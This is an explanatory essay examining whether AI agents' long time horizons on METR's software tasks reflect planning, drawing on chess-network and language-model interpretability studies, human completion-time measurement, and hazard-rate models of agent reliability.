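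An agent can also use all three at once. It might plan the order of the work, fill in a template for each stage and copy a few lines from memory, just as a chess player uses recognition to find candidate moves and then searches among them.

### Code written in one go

METR observed that agents often write code in one go, with fewer actions than a person would take. This behavior is hard to classify as planning or recognition. Recognition would explain how the agents skip the trial and error.

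But the number of actions is a poor measure of planning. Many agents write out a long chain of reasoning before they act, and they can compare several methods there. An agent could also plan without writing anything down. A language model computes each token (a word or part of a word) in one pass through its network. In principle, the network could represent something it will write much later and choose the next token to prepare for it.

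The search may also have taken place before the agent ever received the task, while the model was in training.

### Amortised planning

In amortised planning, a slow search finds good choices for a huge number of situations during training, and a network learns to reproduce them. The network can later give a similar answer in one quick pass, without repeating the search. This is called "amortised" because the computation done in training is spread over many later uses.

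The clearest demonstration comes from chess. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took about 530 million positions from 10 million online games. For each legal move in each position, they had the chess program Stockfish search for a twentieth of a second and estimate the chance of winning. Producing all 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single computer about 24 years. They then trained networks to predict these estimates. A network scores every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one, without looking at any later position.

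The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move was right. Only 1.33% of the starting positions appeared in the training data, so stored answers cannot explain the result.

The network was still weaker than the search it had learnt from, with a rating of 2299 against 2711 in a tournament between programs. It also had trouble finishing games that it was winning easily. When several moves had a score near 100%, it could start on one way of winning, switch to another on the next move and end up with a draw. Ruoss and colleagues had to use Stockfish in such positions to keep the play consistent. The inconsistency arose partly because the network received only the current position, with no record of its earlier moves. But it also shows that a system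 can identify good moves without having settled on a plan that connects them.

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports on a network that learnt to imitate chess moves and played without search. It kept to the rules even in positions very unlike those in its training. It adapted its strategy only partly to Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting places, and to Horde, where one side has a mass of pawns instead of the usual pieces. In these variants it played much worse than programs that search. Against people on Lichess, however, it played Chess960 almost as well as standard chess.

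Amortised planning therefore behaves like a large, flexible template. It can handle new positions as long as what the network learnt from earlier search still applies. When the rules or the goal change, a program that searches can work out the new consequences, while a network without search can only use what it learnt under the old rules or goal.

Language models may acquire some of their programming skill in a similar way. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, point out that developers have reasoning models explore many chains of reasoning and then train them on the successful ones. A model that once needed long trial and error to solve a kind of problem may later solve it directly. If so, the code it writes in one go would reflect planning done during training, and a tester would expect the model to fail on the same changes that expose a template.

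### Look-ahead inside game-playing networks

A network that plays without a search program might still have learnt to look ahead within a single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this on the network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, without the search it normally uses. They chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not, because these were the most likely to require looking ahead.

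The network keeps separate internal values for each square of the board, so the researchers could change the values for one square and see how the choice of move changed. The square where the player's *next* move would land, after the opponent's reply, had an unusually strong effect. Replacing its values with those from a slightly different position lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take that move's probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares averaged only 0.55. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, was enough to cut the probability from 50% to 18% or less. That number controlled how much information flowed from the later move's square to the present move's square.

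The researchers also trained a probe, a small program designed to read information from a network's internal values. It identified the player's next move with 92% accuracy. A probe alone would be weak evidence, because a network can contain information it never uses. The interventions show that this network uses the information, at least in difficult puzzles.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead up to the seventh half-move, which seems to be near the network's limit. The effect depended strongly on the type of position. The network also considered alternative lines of play, and when Cruz disrupted the squares that mattered for one line, the network often switched to another. This comes close to the definition of planning, because the network's present choice changed when a future consequence did.

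*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can leave a box stuck for good. The agent had learnt by trial and error and had no built-in planning program, but it formed internal plans, and altering those plans changed what it did. It also played better when it had extra time to compute before moving.

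These networks show that learning from experience can produce look-ahead as well as recognition, so the sceptics' unstated premise is false as a general rule. The two can also conflict within one network. Sandmann and colleagues read off Leela's top-ranked move after each of its 15 layers and found thousands of puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. The winning move was usually a sacrifice, and the last layers shifted the output toward safer play, which is sensible in most games. When the researchers weakened this bias toward safety, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

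Human experts can miss a better move because a familiar one holds their attention. Leela, by contrast, had computed the better move, but its learned preference for familiar moves overrode it. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that a system failed to look ahead.

### Look-ahead inside language models

Language models learn mostly from text rather than from games with clear winners, so they might not develop the same ability. Researchers have often tested them on rhyming couplets because a poet who picks the rhyme first can build the second line around it.

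In the best-known result, published in 2025, Lindsey and colleagues studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. After a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model compared his hunger to a starving rabbit. They found a representation of "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed it, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it.

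Results for other models conflict. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). When they altered each model's internal values near the end of the first line to favour a different rhyme, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. They concluded that planning of this kind is universal. They also took second lines that the models had written, removed the final word, and had the models complete them without the first line. The models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line had helped to prepare for it.

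Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. They required an internal representation of a future word that both causes the model to write that word and shapes the text before it. One simple test was a sentence that calls for the word "accountant", where the model has to choose "an" first. Only Qwen-3 models with 14 billion parameters or more consistently planned ahead in this way, and suppressing their representation of "accountant" made them worse at choosing "an". On couplets, however, even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely prepared for its rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen made it use a different rhyme, the new words leading up to the rhyme suited it no better than the original words had.

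Part of the disagreement may come from where the researchers intervened. A model can look back at the last word of the first line whenever it needs a rhyme, so altering the information stored there may have the same effect as changing the word. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared that word with the line break after it. In large models from three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the line break. But changing the information there redirected the rhyme only in Google's Gemma-3-27B, about 63% of the time at best. The other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, kept relying on the original word. Most of the large models therefore held information about the rhyme at the line break without using it.

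The most direct evidence of planning in code comes from a small model, Gemma-2-2B. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) examined how it wrote short Python programs. In one task, the program had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which Python numbers as item 1. When the model was about to write a comma, it already represented the "1" that it would write eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. On other tasks, and even at other points in the same program, the model showed no such preparation and appeared to improvise.

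Eight tokens is less than a line of prose, and a four-hour task requires much longer plans. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures how many steps a model can work out before it writes anything. The model gets a diagram in which several paths of equal length lead out from a centre, and it has to say which first step leads to a given endpoint. All the first steps look alike, so the model must trace the whole path internally to do better than guessing.

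A tiny network trained only on this task managed three steps, and OpenAI's GPT-4o managed five after special training. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, managed seven from a few examples, with its written reasoning switched off. The researchers credited a model with a number of steps if it did detectably better than chance, so these figures do not mean reliable success. When models were allowed to write out the steps, they quickly learnt to solve paths of twenty steps, the longest in the test.

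This limit is not a fixed property of such networks, and better training could produce deeper internal planning. The researchers trained each model on paths of a single length and rewarded only the final answer. Models trained on five-step paths could handle up to eight steps, although training directly on six, seven or eight steps had failed. In earlier work, Saparov and colleagues mixed easy and hard cases in training and got small networks to at least 15 steps.

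Models also seem to plan only a short way ahead while they write out their reasoning. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal values at each point in the reasoning. One task was to say whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. The probe did no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, and then the probe's accuracy rose above 90%. On some easier questions, the probe could roughly predict the answer from the start. The researchers attribute this to a general impression based on familiar patterns, since the probe could still predict the precise answer only near the end.

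Current agents therefore probably don't work out four hours of dependent steps silently before they write a program. When they write code in one go, they more plausibly rely on learnt solutions and planning in written reasoning, with some short look-ahead as they write. However, the evidence on internal planning comes mostly from small models and artificial tasks, and the ability grew with model size in several of these experiments.

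### Crystallised and fluid intelligence

Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, the use of knowledge and skills a person already has, from fluid intelligence, the ability to work out something new. Some people who write about AI use the same terms for the difference between what a model has learnt and what it can work out on the spot. One way to make this precise is to count a system's performance with very little computation as crystallised, and any improvement from further thinking as fluid.

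Chess programs show how much a trained network and search can each contribute. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, Leela's network had a rating of 2292 when it chose moves on its own and 2858 when it could also search. With that gap, the version with search would be expected to score about 96% of the points against the version without it. Leela's network already does some looking ahead in a single pass, so the division between network and search is not the same as the one between recognition and planning. The network also learns from training games that use search, so it can come to reach conclusions in a single pass that once required a search.

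Crystallised and fluid intelligence are better treated as two ends of a continuum. The crystallised end consists of rules of thumb that work only in particular situations. The fluid end is a general understanding of how things work, which lets a system invent methods for problems unlike any it has seen. A stored answer belongs near the crystallised end, and a template is further towards the fluid end, especially if it has many slots and applies to many kinds of task.

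On this view, language models are strong mainly in crystallised ability and much weaker than people in fluid ability. Their horizons could then rise quickly in software, where developers have plenty of examples and can check answers automatically, without rising as quickly elsewhere. Models might also struggle with very long tasks, because fewer complete examples exist to learn from.

Supporters of the view acknowledge good reasons to doubt that the imbalance is so large. Language models have become much better at chess, although the amount of chess in their general training text has probably changed little. They also do better on many problems when they have more time to reason, which would be surprising if they only retrieved what they had learnt. Some models do well on puzzles designed to be unfamiliar, though developers may have trained them on similar puzzles.

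People also learn to do long projects by doing similar ones. Students who have written only three-paragraph essays often struggle with their first long research paper, and researchers who run projects well have usually completed a few before. If we accept that people who learned this way can plan, we shouldn't conclude that a model can't plan just because it has practiced on similar tasks.

However, a person may need only a few earlier projects, while a model may need a great many examples. People can also learn from the project they are working on and apply the lessons before it ends. But people learn short tasks from fewer examples too, so this may be a general difference in how fast people and models learn, not one specific to planning.

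## What human completion time measures

The argument that a long horizon shows planning rests on the premise that tasks which take people longer require planning further ahead. Whether that is true depends on what people do during that time, and they spend only some of it planning.

### How people spend the time

One task in METR's original suite is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster. This requires rewriting the slow parts in CUDA, a system for programming graphics chips, without changing what the program does. A skilled person needs about eight hours, which might be divided as follows. The figures are invented, but each activity is a normal part of such work.

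| Activity | Hours | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the instructions and the existing code | 1 | Knowing the code |
| Looking up how CUDA works | 1.5 | Knowing CUDA |
| Typing | 1 | Typing faster |
| Waiting for the program to run | 1 | A faster computer |
| Trying versions that fail or are too slow | 2.5 | Experience or better planning |
| Deciding what to rewrite and in what order | 1 | Experience or better planning |

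Only the last hour is clearly spent planning. Some of the trial and error may also be planning, when a failed version leads the person to change the next steps. But trial and error can also replace planning. Someone who thought carefully about the chip's memory at the start might avoid most of the failed versions and finish in six hours, so a longer time can mean that a person planned less.

A long task may need hardly any planning. Installing a series of programs can take an afternoon if each installation must finish before the next can start, yet the person doing it may have nothing to decide. By contrast, one of de Groot's chess experts calculated ten half-moves ahead to choose a single move.

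There is a little evidence about how METR's baseliners spent their time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later version of METR's original paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe watching recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Baseliners also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to redirect network traffic from one port to another, although METR had designed the tasks to need little background. Kwa and colleagues did not measure planning separately.

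Agents have less to look up, so they could skip much of that quarter of the work without planning any better than the baseliners did. METR would still count the task at its full length.

METR also measures time differently for tasks of different lengths. For tasks of a few seconds, METR's own staff used a special app that left out the time spent reading general instructions, but the times for most longer tasks include it. For the RE-Bench problems, METR gave people eight hours to get the best result they could, and it counts each one as an eight-hour task. METR chose that time budget, and some people might have reached the same result in much less time.

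### Contractors and maintainers

How long a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with maintainers, who look after the code and know it well. They used six tasks from five recent issues in one of METR's own code repositories. The maintainers had solved these as part of their normal work. The comparison covers only four of the tasks because the other two have no contractor times.

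| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a missing folder | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| Change a statistical resampling step | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 min |
| Part of the issue that METR split | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min |

METR summarises the result as contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The gap is large, but it comes from four small tasks in one repository. The contractor's solution to the resampling task also needed changes before the maintainers could use it, so a finished solution would have taken longer. On the split issue, the contractor worked on a slightly different version.

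The maintainers were faster largely because of what they already knew. Kwa and colleagues explain that a maintainer can guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs in the same code, and knows where to look for it. Chess masters rely on this kind of recognition. The contractors sometimes had to find out what a tool or statistical technique was before they could start.

Suppose an agent fixes a bug that takes a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 200. METR would record a success on a 20-minute task if it timed the maintainer and on a 200-minute task if it timed the contractor, even though the agent's work and planning were the same.

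Contractors are still a good choice for comparison because an agent is usually new to the code too. METR ran agents based on three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) on the six tasks. The agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would. None managed to add the comments to the ten files in about 30 attempts, although a maintainer needed only five minutes.

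The agents and the contractors had trouble with different things. The agents knew tools and techniques that some contractors had to look up, but they struggled with the larger context of a real codebase. Contractor time may therefore predict an agent's success fairly well even when it mostly reflects difficulties the agent does not have.

### Errors that shift the trend and errors that tilt it

If maintainers were always *k* times as fast as contractors, using their times instead would not change the doubling time. Every task length would be divided by *k*. METR's curve depends only on the ratio of a task's length to the horizon, so dividing every horizon by *k* as well would give the same fit, and the trend line would move down without changing its slope.

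A tenfold ratio is about 3.3 doublings. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would reach any given horizon in maintainer time about a year after they reached it in contractor time.

A ratio of contractor to maintainer time that grows with task length has a different effect from a constant one. In the example below, the horizon in contractor time doubles every four months, and the ratio either stays at 4 or grows steadily from 4 on one-hour tasks to 8 on sixteen-hour tasks.

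| Month | Horizon in contractor time | In maintainer time, constant ratio | In maintainer time, growing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 h | 15 min | 15 min |
| 4 | 2 h | 30 min | 25 min |
| 8 | 4 h | 1 h | 42 min |
| 12 | 8 h | 2 h | 1 h 11 min |
| 16 | 16 h | 4 h | 2 h |

With the growing ratio, the horizon in maintainer time doubles only three times in sixteen months, or once every 5.3 months. The trend is still a straight line on METR's chart because the ratio grows by the same proportion with each doubling. If the ratio grew only on tasks longer than a day, the line would bend at that point.

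Forecasts are much more sensitive to an error in the doubling time than to an error in the current horizon. Kwa and colleagues work this out for o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a month of human work, or 167 hours, would take about eight more doublings, which is 4.8 years at their doubling time of 218 days. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be one doubling, or 0.6 years, later. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later.

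METR's limited evidence suggests that the ratio of contractor to maintainer time shrinks as tasks get longer. In the comparison above, the contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer than the maintainers on every task, including the one that took a maintainer 20 minutes. They may have needed roughly the same time to learn the repository for each task, and that time would make up a smaller share of a longer task. But three of the four tasks took a maintainer five minutes, so this pattern depends on a single longer one.

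METR found a similar pattern in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from issues in public code repositories. The benchmark's annotators estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR then timed its own baseliners on six of the issues. Four issues estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean of these times is 33 minutes, but METR had used 4 minutes for this group in its calculations. The other two issues, estimated at one to four hours, took between two and three hours, close to the two hours METR had used.

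The choice of human times could therefore greatly affect the trend. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon rose about sixfold on METR's own tasks, from 6.4 to 39 minutes, but about sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified, from 50 seconds to 51 minutes. Kwa and colleagues think that low estimates for easy issues probably made the SWE-bench trend steeper. The benchmarks also contain different tasks, so the time estimates may explain only part of the gap. A similar error in METR's own suite should be smaller, because its tasks need less background knowledge.

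### When longer tasks are not harder

Even if METR knew exactly how long people need for each task, a task that takes people longer might be no harder for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by using AI results to estimate how hard each task is for AI, then comparing those estimates with human completion times.

They used item-response theory, the statistics behind many school and university tests. A test-maker can estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together, from who answered what correctly. A question that only the best students get right must be hard. Nguyen and Fithian treated each AI as a student and each task as a question. If AI *j* has ability *α* and task *i* has difficulty *θ*, the chance of success *p* follows

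$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j - \beta\,\theta_i$$

where *β* sets how strongly difficulty affects success. They then let average difficulty follow a flexible curve, called a spline, as human time increases. METR's method allows only a straight line in the logarithm of time. The spline can be steep in some places and flat in others, but it cannot go down. Nguyen and Fithian also allowed individual tasks, and whole families of similar tasks, to be harder or easier than their length suggests.

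The curve is almost flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so an agent that can do 5-minute tasks in this suite can probably do many of the 25-minute ones too. The baseliners' recordings suggest a possible explanation, which nobody has tested. If reading instructions and submitting the answer take up to three quarters of the time on short tasks, a 12-minute task may differ from a 6-minute one mainly in how much there is to read.

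Nguyen and Fithian tested the flexible curve by repeatedly leaving out a fifth of the task families, fitting the curve to the rest, and predicting the results on the missing tasks. Their model did better than a slightly improved version of METR's on all twelve measures. Letting AI difficulty differ from human time moved horizons outside METR's confidence intervals for some of the six AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. In March, METR (2026) had thought this relatively unlikely. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves were almost the same, so the flat stretch hardly affects the long horizons that people now discuss.

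GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks suggested that much of a task's difficulty doesn't depend on its length, and the other AIs' results follow the same pattern. Under METR's simple model, where only length and chance matter, every run should have the same result in about 60% of AI-task pairs. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened in 83% of pairs.

Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long because METR ignores differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. METR's horizons describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. An agent that already passes most tasks has little room to improve, so unusually hard tasks lower its average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. Moss estimates that correcting for this changes forecast dates by no more than about a year, because it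 lowers all the horizons by a similar factor.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the AIs' abilities without converting them to hours. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how able AIs are at these tasks, with hours as a convenient but somewhat inaccurate label. Like METR's curve, these abilities may combine planning, programming knowledge and careful execution in one number.

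*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reaches a similar view from a set of mathematical programming puzzles. It fitted both METR's curve and one in which success declines exponentially with human time. The two curves ranked the models in almost the same order and gave broadly similar horizons. Since curves based on different assumptions fit about equally well, a good fit is not evidence for any particular account of how a model solves the puzzles.

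### How uncertain the human times are

ErnestScribbler's November reanalysis treats the human times as uncertain, which makes the confidence intervals for the horizons 14% wider. This is a modest change given how wide they already were.

Including baseliners' failed attempts, which METR discards, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If one baseliner solves a task in two hours and another gives up after five, METR records the task's length as two hours. But the failed attempt is some evidence that the task usually takes longer, and a longer estimate raises the horizon of any agent that can do the task.

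METR left out the failed attempts because, according to Kwa and colleagues, baseliners often gave up when they lacked the right expertise or when the pay scheme made it worthwhile to move on to another task. METR also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, using the same method it uses for AI. The result was about an hour and a half, though one might expect about eight hours, since baseliners were paid for up to that long per task. METR considers the figure artificially low, but it shows how much the incentives can affect the result.

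Other choices matter less. In a January note, METR estimates that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would make the human times about 25% longer. Timing the most skilled engineers, such as those at AI companies, would give shorter times, because they would be faster than METR's baseliners.

ErnestScribbler's doubling times hardly changed, and METR's note gives a reason to expect this. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with length changes the slope only slightly. If the human times were right for the shortest tasks and gradually became three times too long for the longest, the doubling time would be off by a little over a tenth.

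This defence is weaker for the recent trend, which covers a much smaller range. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Mythos Preview, the measured horizon rose from about 1 hour to at least 16 hours, or four doublings. If the times for the 16-hour tasks were three times too long and those for the one-hour tasks were right, the true increase would be 2.4 doublings. Such an error could easily go unnoticed, because METR (2026) estimated most of the longest times instead of measuring them. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has warned that a systematic error in the long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

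### Outside software

Human time is a much less consistent guide to AI difficulty across different kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and computer use. The data were often rough, but overall they suggested that horizons were growing at a similar rate across domains. The horizons themselves were about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter in tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, an agent with a ten-hour software horizon would have a horizon of 6 to 15 minutes on those tasks.

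METR attributes the gap partly to poor perception. An agent that cannot see exactly where a button is may fail a two-minute task that requires no planning. A short horizon is therefore no better evidence of poor planning than a long one is of good planning. In a more extreme case from METR's January note, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes at making coffee in the real world.

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) tests computer use on longer jobs, such as filing an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent tested, based on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them. On METR's software tasks, the earlier Opus 4.6 has an estimated success rate of roughly three quarters at that length. Strict scoring explains part of the gap, because an agent must meet every requirement to complete an OSWorld task, and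 tasks average 27 requirements. With partial credit, the same OSWorld agent scored 54.8%. Newer models may do better.

Within computer use, agents still tend to do worse on longer tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, whose tasks take a median of about two minutes, while success on OSWorld 2.0 falls towards zero on the longest tasks. But *OSWORLD 2.0* also reports that tasks people find easy often remain hard for agents. Some agents lost track of requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, or guessed when they should have asked the user.

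Task length appears not to affect models' success on SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of about 1,400 real freelance programming jobs, each with the price the client paid. Higher-paid jobs should generally take longer, but OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. METR did not explain this in its January note. Clients may also pay more because the work is urgent or their budgets are bigger, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with measured times would be.

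Nguyen and Fithian also mention that METR found little correlation between human completion time and AI success in video understanding, and that a study by Mertens and colleagues found that human time predicted success poorly across a broad range of work. Even within technical work, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports far shorter horizons on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google than METR's trend suggests.

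Adam Scholl thinks we should expect these differences. In *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, he argues that tasks can be hard in too many ways for time to serve as a common unit. Digging a canal across Mexico with a shovel would take a huge amount of physical work, persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine would take influence over another person, and discovering the laws of electromagnetism took new ideas. All three would take someone a very long time, but being good at one is little evidence of being good at the others. Scholl also doubts that "a long time horizon" is a useful description of what made Isaac Newton or James Watt exceptional.

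One reader replied that a measure of AI need not also work for people. Working memory limits much of what people can do, but it might hardly matter for a being with far more of it, which would have other limits. This answers the point about Newton but creates another problem for METR's measure, because if AI systems have different limits from people, there is less reason to expect the time a person needs for a task to match its difficulty for an AI.

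### Why the measure is still useful

Human completion time predicts AI success well within METR's software tasks. In the original suite, the logarithm of human time accounted for about four fifths of the variation between tasks in average success rate. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated task difficulty from AI models' results and found an equally close relationship between difficulty and human time on METR's tasks, with each extra unit of difficulty corresponding to 2.26 times as much human time.

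These results are compatible with the flat stretch because the suite covers such a wide range of task lengths. Human time may not separate a 5-minute task from a 20-minute one, but it reliably separates both from a task that takes a day. It is also easier to understand than a benchmark score. Most people have some idea of what a day of programming involves, but a score of 60% means little to someone who has never seen the questions.

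METR makes a fairly modest claim for its measure. In its January note, it puts more trust in the slope of the long-run trend than in any model's exact horizon. The reader who defended the trend for its regularity compared it to scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall as developers use more data and computing power. AI researchers rely on these laws without a full theory of why they hold.

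A regular trend does not explain why agents fail more often at longer tasks. Some of the extra steps may require planning, but every extra step is also another chance to make a mistake, so success rates could fall with length even if an agent knew in advance what to do at each step.

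## Whether reliable execution explains long horizons

An agent's horizon could grow simply because it fails at fewer steps. That would be an improvement in execution, meaning carrying out known steps correctly, no matter who or what chose them. For example, an agent can know all six steps of the standard method for moving an online shop's orders into a new database and still copy the wrong table in the third. If agents now make fewer of these mistakes and fix more of the ones they make, they can finish longer tasks without planning any further ahead than before.

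Small gains in reliability can lengthen the horizon a lot. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing *n* steps is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, which drops to one half at

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this progress can look like a slowdown on tests made of short tasks, where 99% is already close to perfect. An agent can also reach 693 steps by making mistakes at 1% of steps but repairing nine out of ten of them.

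### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's results, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Statisticians use the word hazard for the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far. Ord assumed that an agent's hazard stays the same throughout a task. An agent with a 50% chance at a 4-hour task then has a 25% chance at an 8-hour task, because it has to get through two 4-hour stretches, and a 12.5% chance at a 12-hour one. In general, if *t* is the human completion time and *h* the 50% horizon,

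$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

The horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work by carrying on for twice as long.

Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322*h*, which is 77 minutes for an agent with a 4-hour horizon. A 16-hour task is four half-lives long, so the agent has a 1 in 16 chance of completing it, or 6%. For the same agent, METR's fitted curve, with a steepness of 0.86, gave an 80% horizon of 48 minutes and a 23% chance of completing the 16-hour task. The curve predicts lower success rates on short tasks than a constant hazard does, and higher rates on long ones.

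Ord thought at first that the two curves fitted METR's data about equally well, and preferred the constant hazard because it needs only one number per agent. But Kwa and colleagues had found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard makes them only about three times shorter. Hamilton (2026) then tried the Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change during a task:

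$$p = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's curve. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard.

The three curves give these predictions for an agent with a 4-hour horizon:

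| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success at 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.5 min | 77 min | 6% |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 12 s | 36 min | 20% |
| METR's curve, *b* = 0.86 | 1 min 9 s | 48 min | 23% |

Choosing between the Weibull curve and METR's is harder. Hamilton found that each curve fitted seven of the models better than the other did, with METR's slightly ahead overall. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the two did about equally well at predicting results on task families left out of the fit. Their predictions differ mainly for very short tasks, so nobody knows what length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time.

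Hamilton also found that newer models had a much lower hazard than older ones, while *k* showed no clear trend. Agents that simply made fewer mistakes at every stage would produce this pattern, but so could agents that planned better or knew more, if that made them less likely to fail at every stage.

### Tasks of the same length

A falling hazard could mean that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task, perhaps because an agent that has understood a task rarely fails at it later. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, even if the hazard is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 16 hours on half of all tasks and 1 hour on the other half. Its average success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks and 25% on sixteen-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gave 73% at one hour would give less than 1% at sixteen hours. The average falls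 more slowly because nearly all the successes on very long tasks come from the easy half.

Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that any curve of METR's form with a steepness of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard. It could also come from tasks in which the hazard rises. The curve therefore can't show whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works through a task.

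METR's repeated runs show that tasks of similar length differ a great deal in how often a model passes them. GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon on every run and failed another third on every run. If it had an even chance on every run, it would pass all six of METR's usual runs on one task in 64 and fail all six on another one in 64, so only about 3% of tasks would have uniform results, rather than two thirds.

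Random slips therefore can't explain most of these results. Familiarity, missing skills and faulty scorers are more likely causes. If a scorer rejects correct solutions, improving the agent wouldn't help.

Missing skills could produce Ord's curve even without any slips. Suppose each task combines small pieces of work from a large pool, and an agent always fails 2% of the pieces and always gets the rest right. It would pass about half of the tasks with 34 pieces and a quarter of those with 68, the same rates a constant hazard would give. Yet it would get the same result every time it repeated a task. Training would lengthen its horizon by teaching it the missing pieces, not by making it more reliable at the ones it already knew. Reliability probably matters most in the remaining third of GPT-5's tasks, where the same agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

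### Following a plan that is already given

Researchers can measure execution on its own by giving a model the plan. Sinha and colleagues did this with a running sum. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to the total. The model never had to decide what to do next, and it had all the information it needed.

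All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Larger models lasted for more turns than smaller ones that were just as good at a single turn, so greater size made the models more reliable even though the task required no planning.

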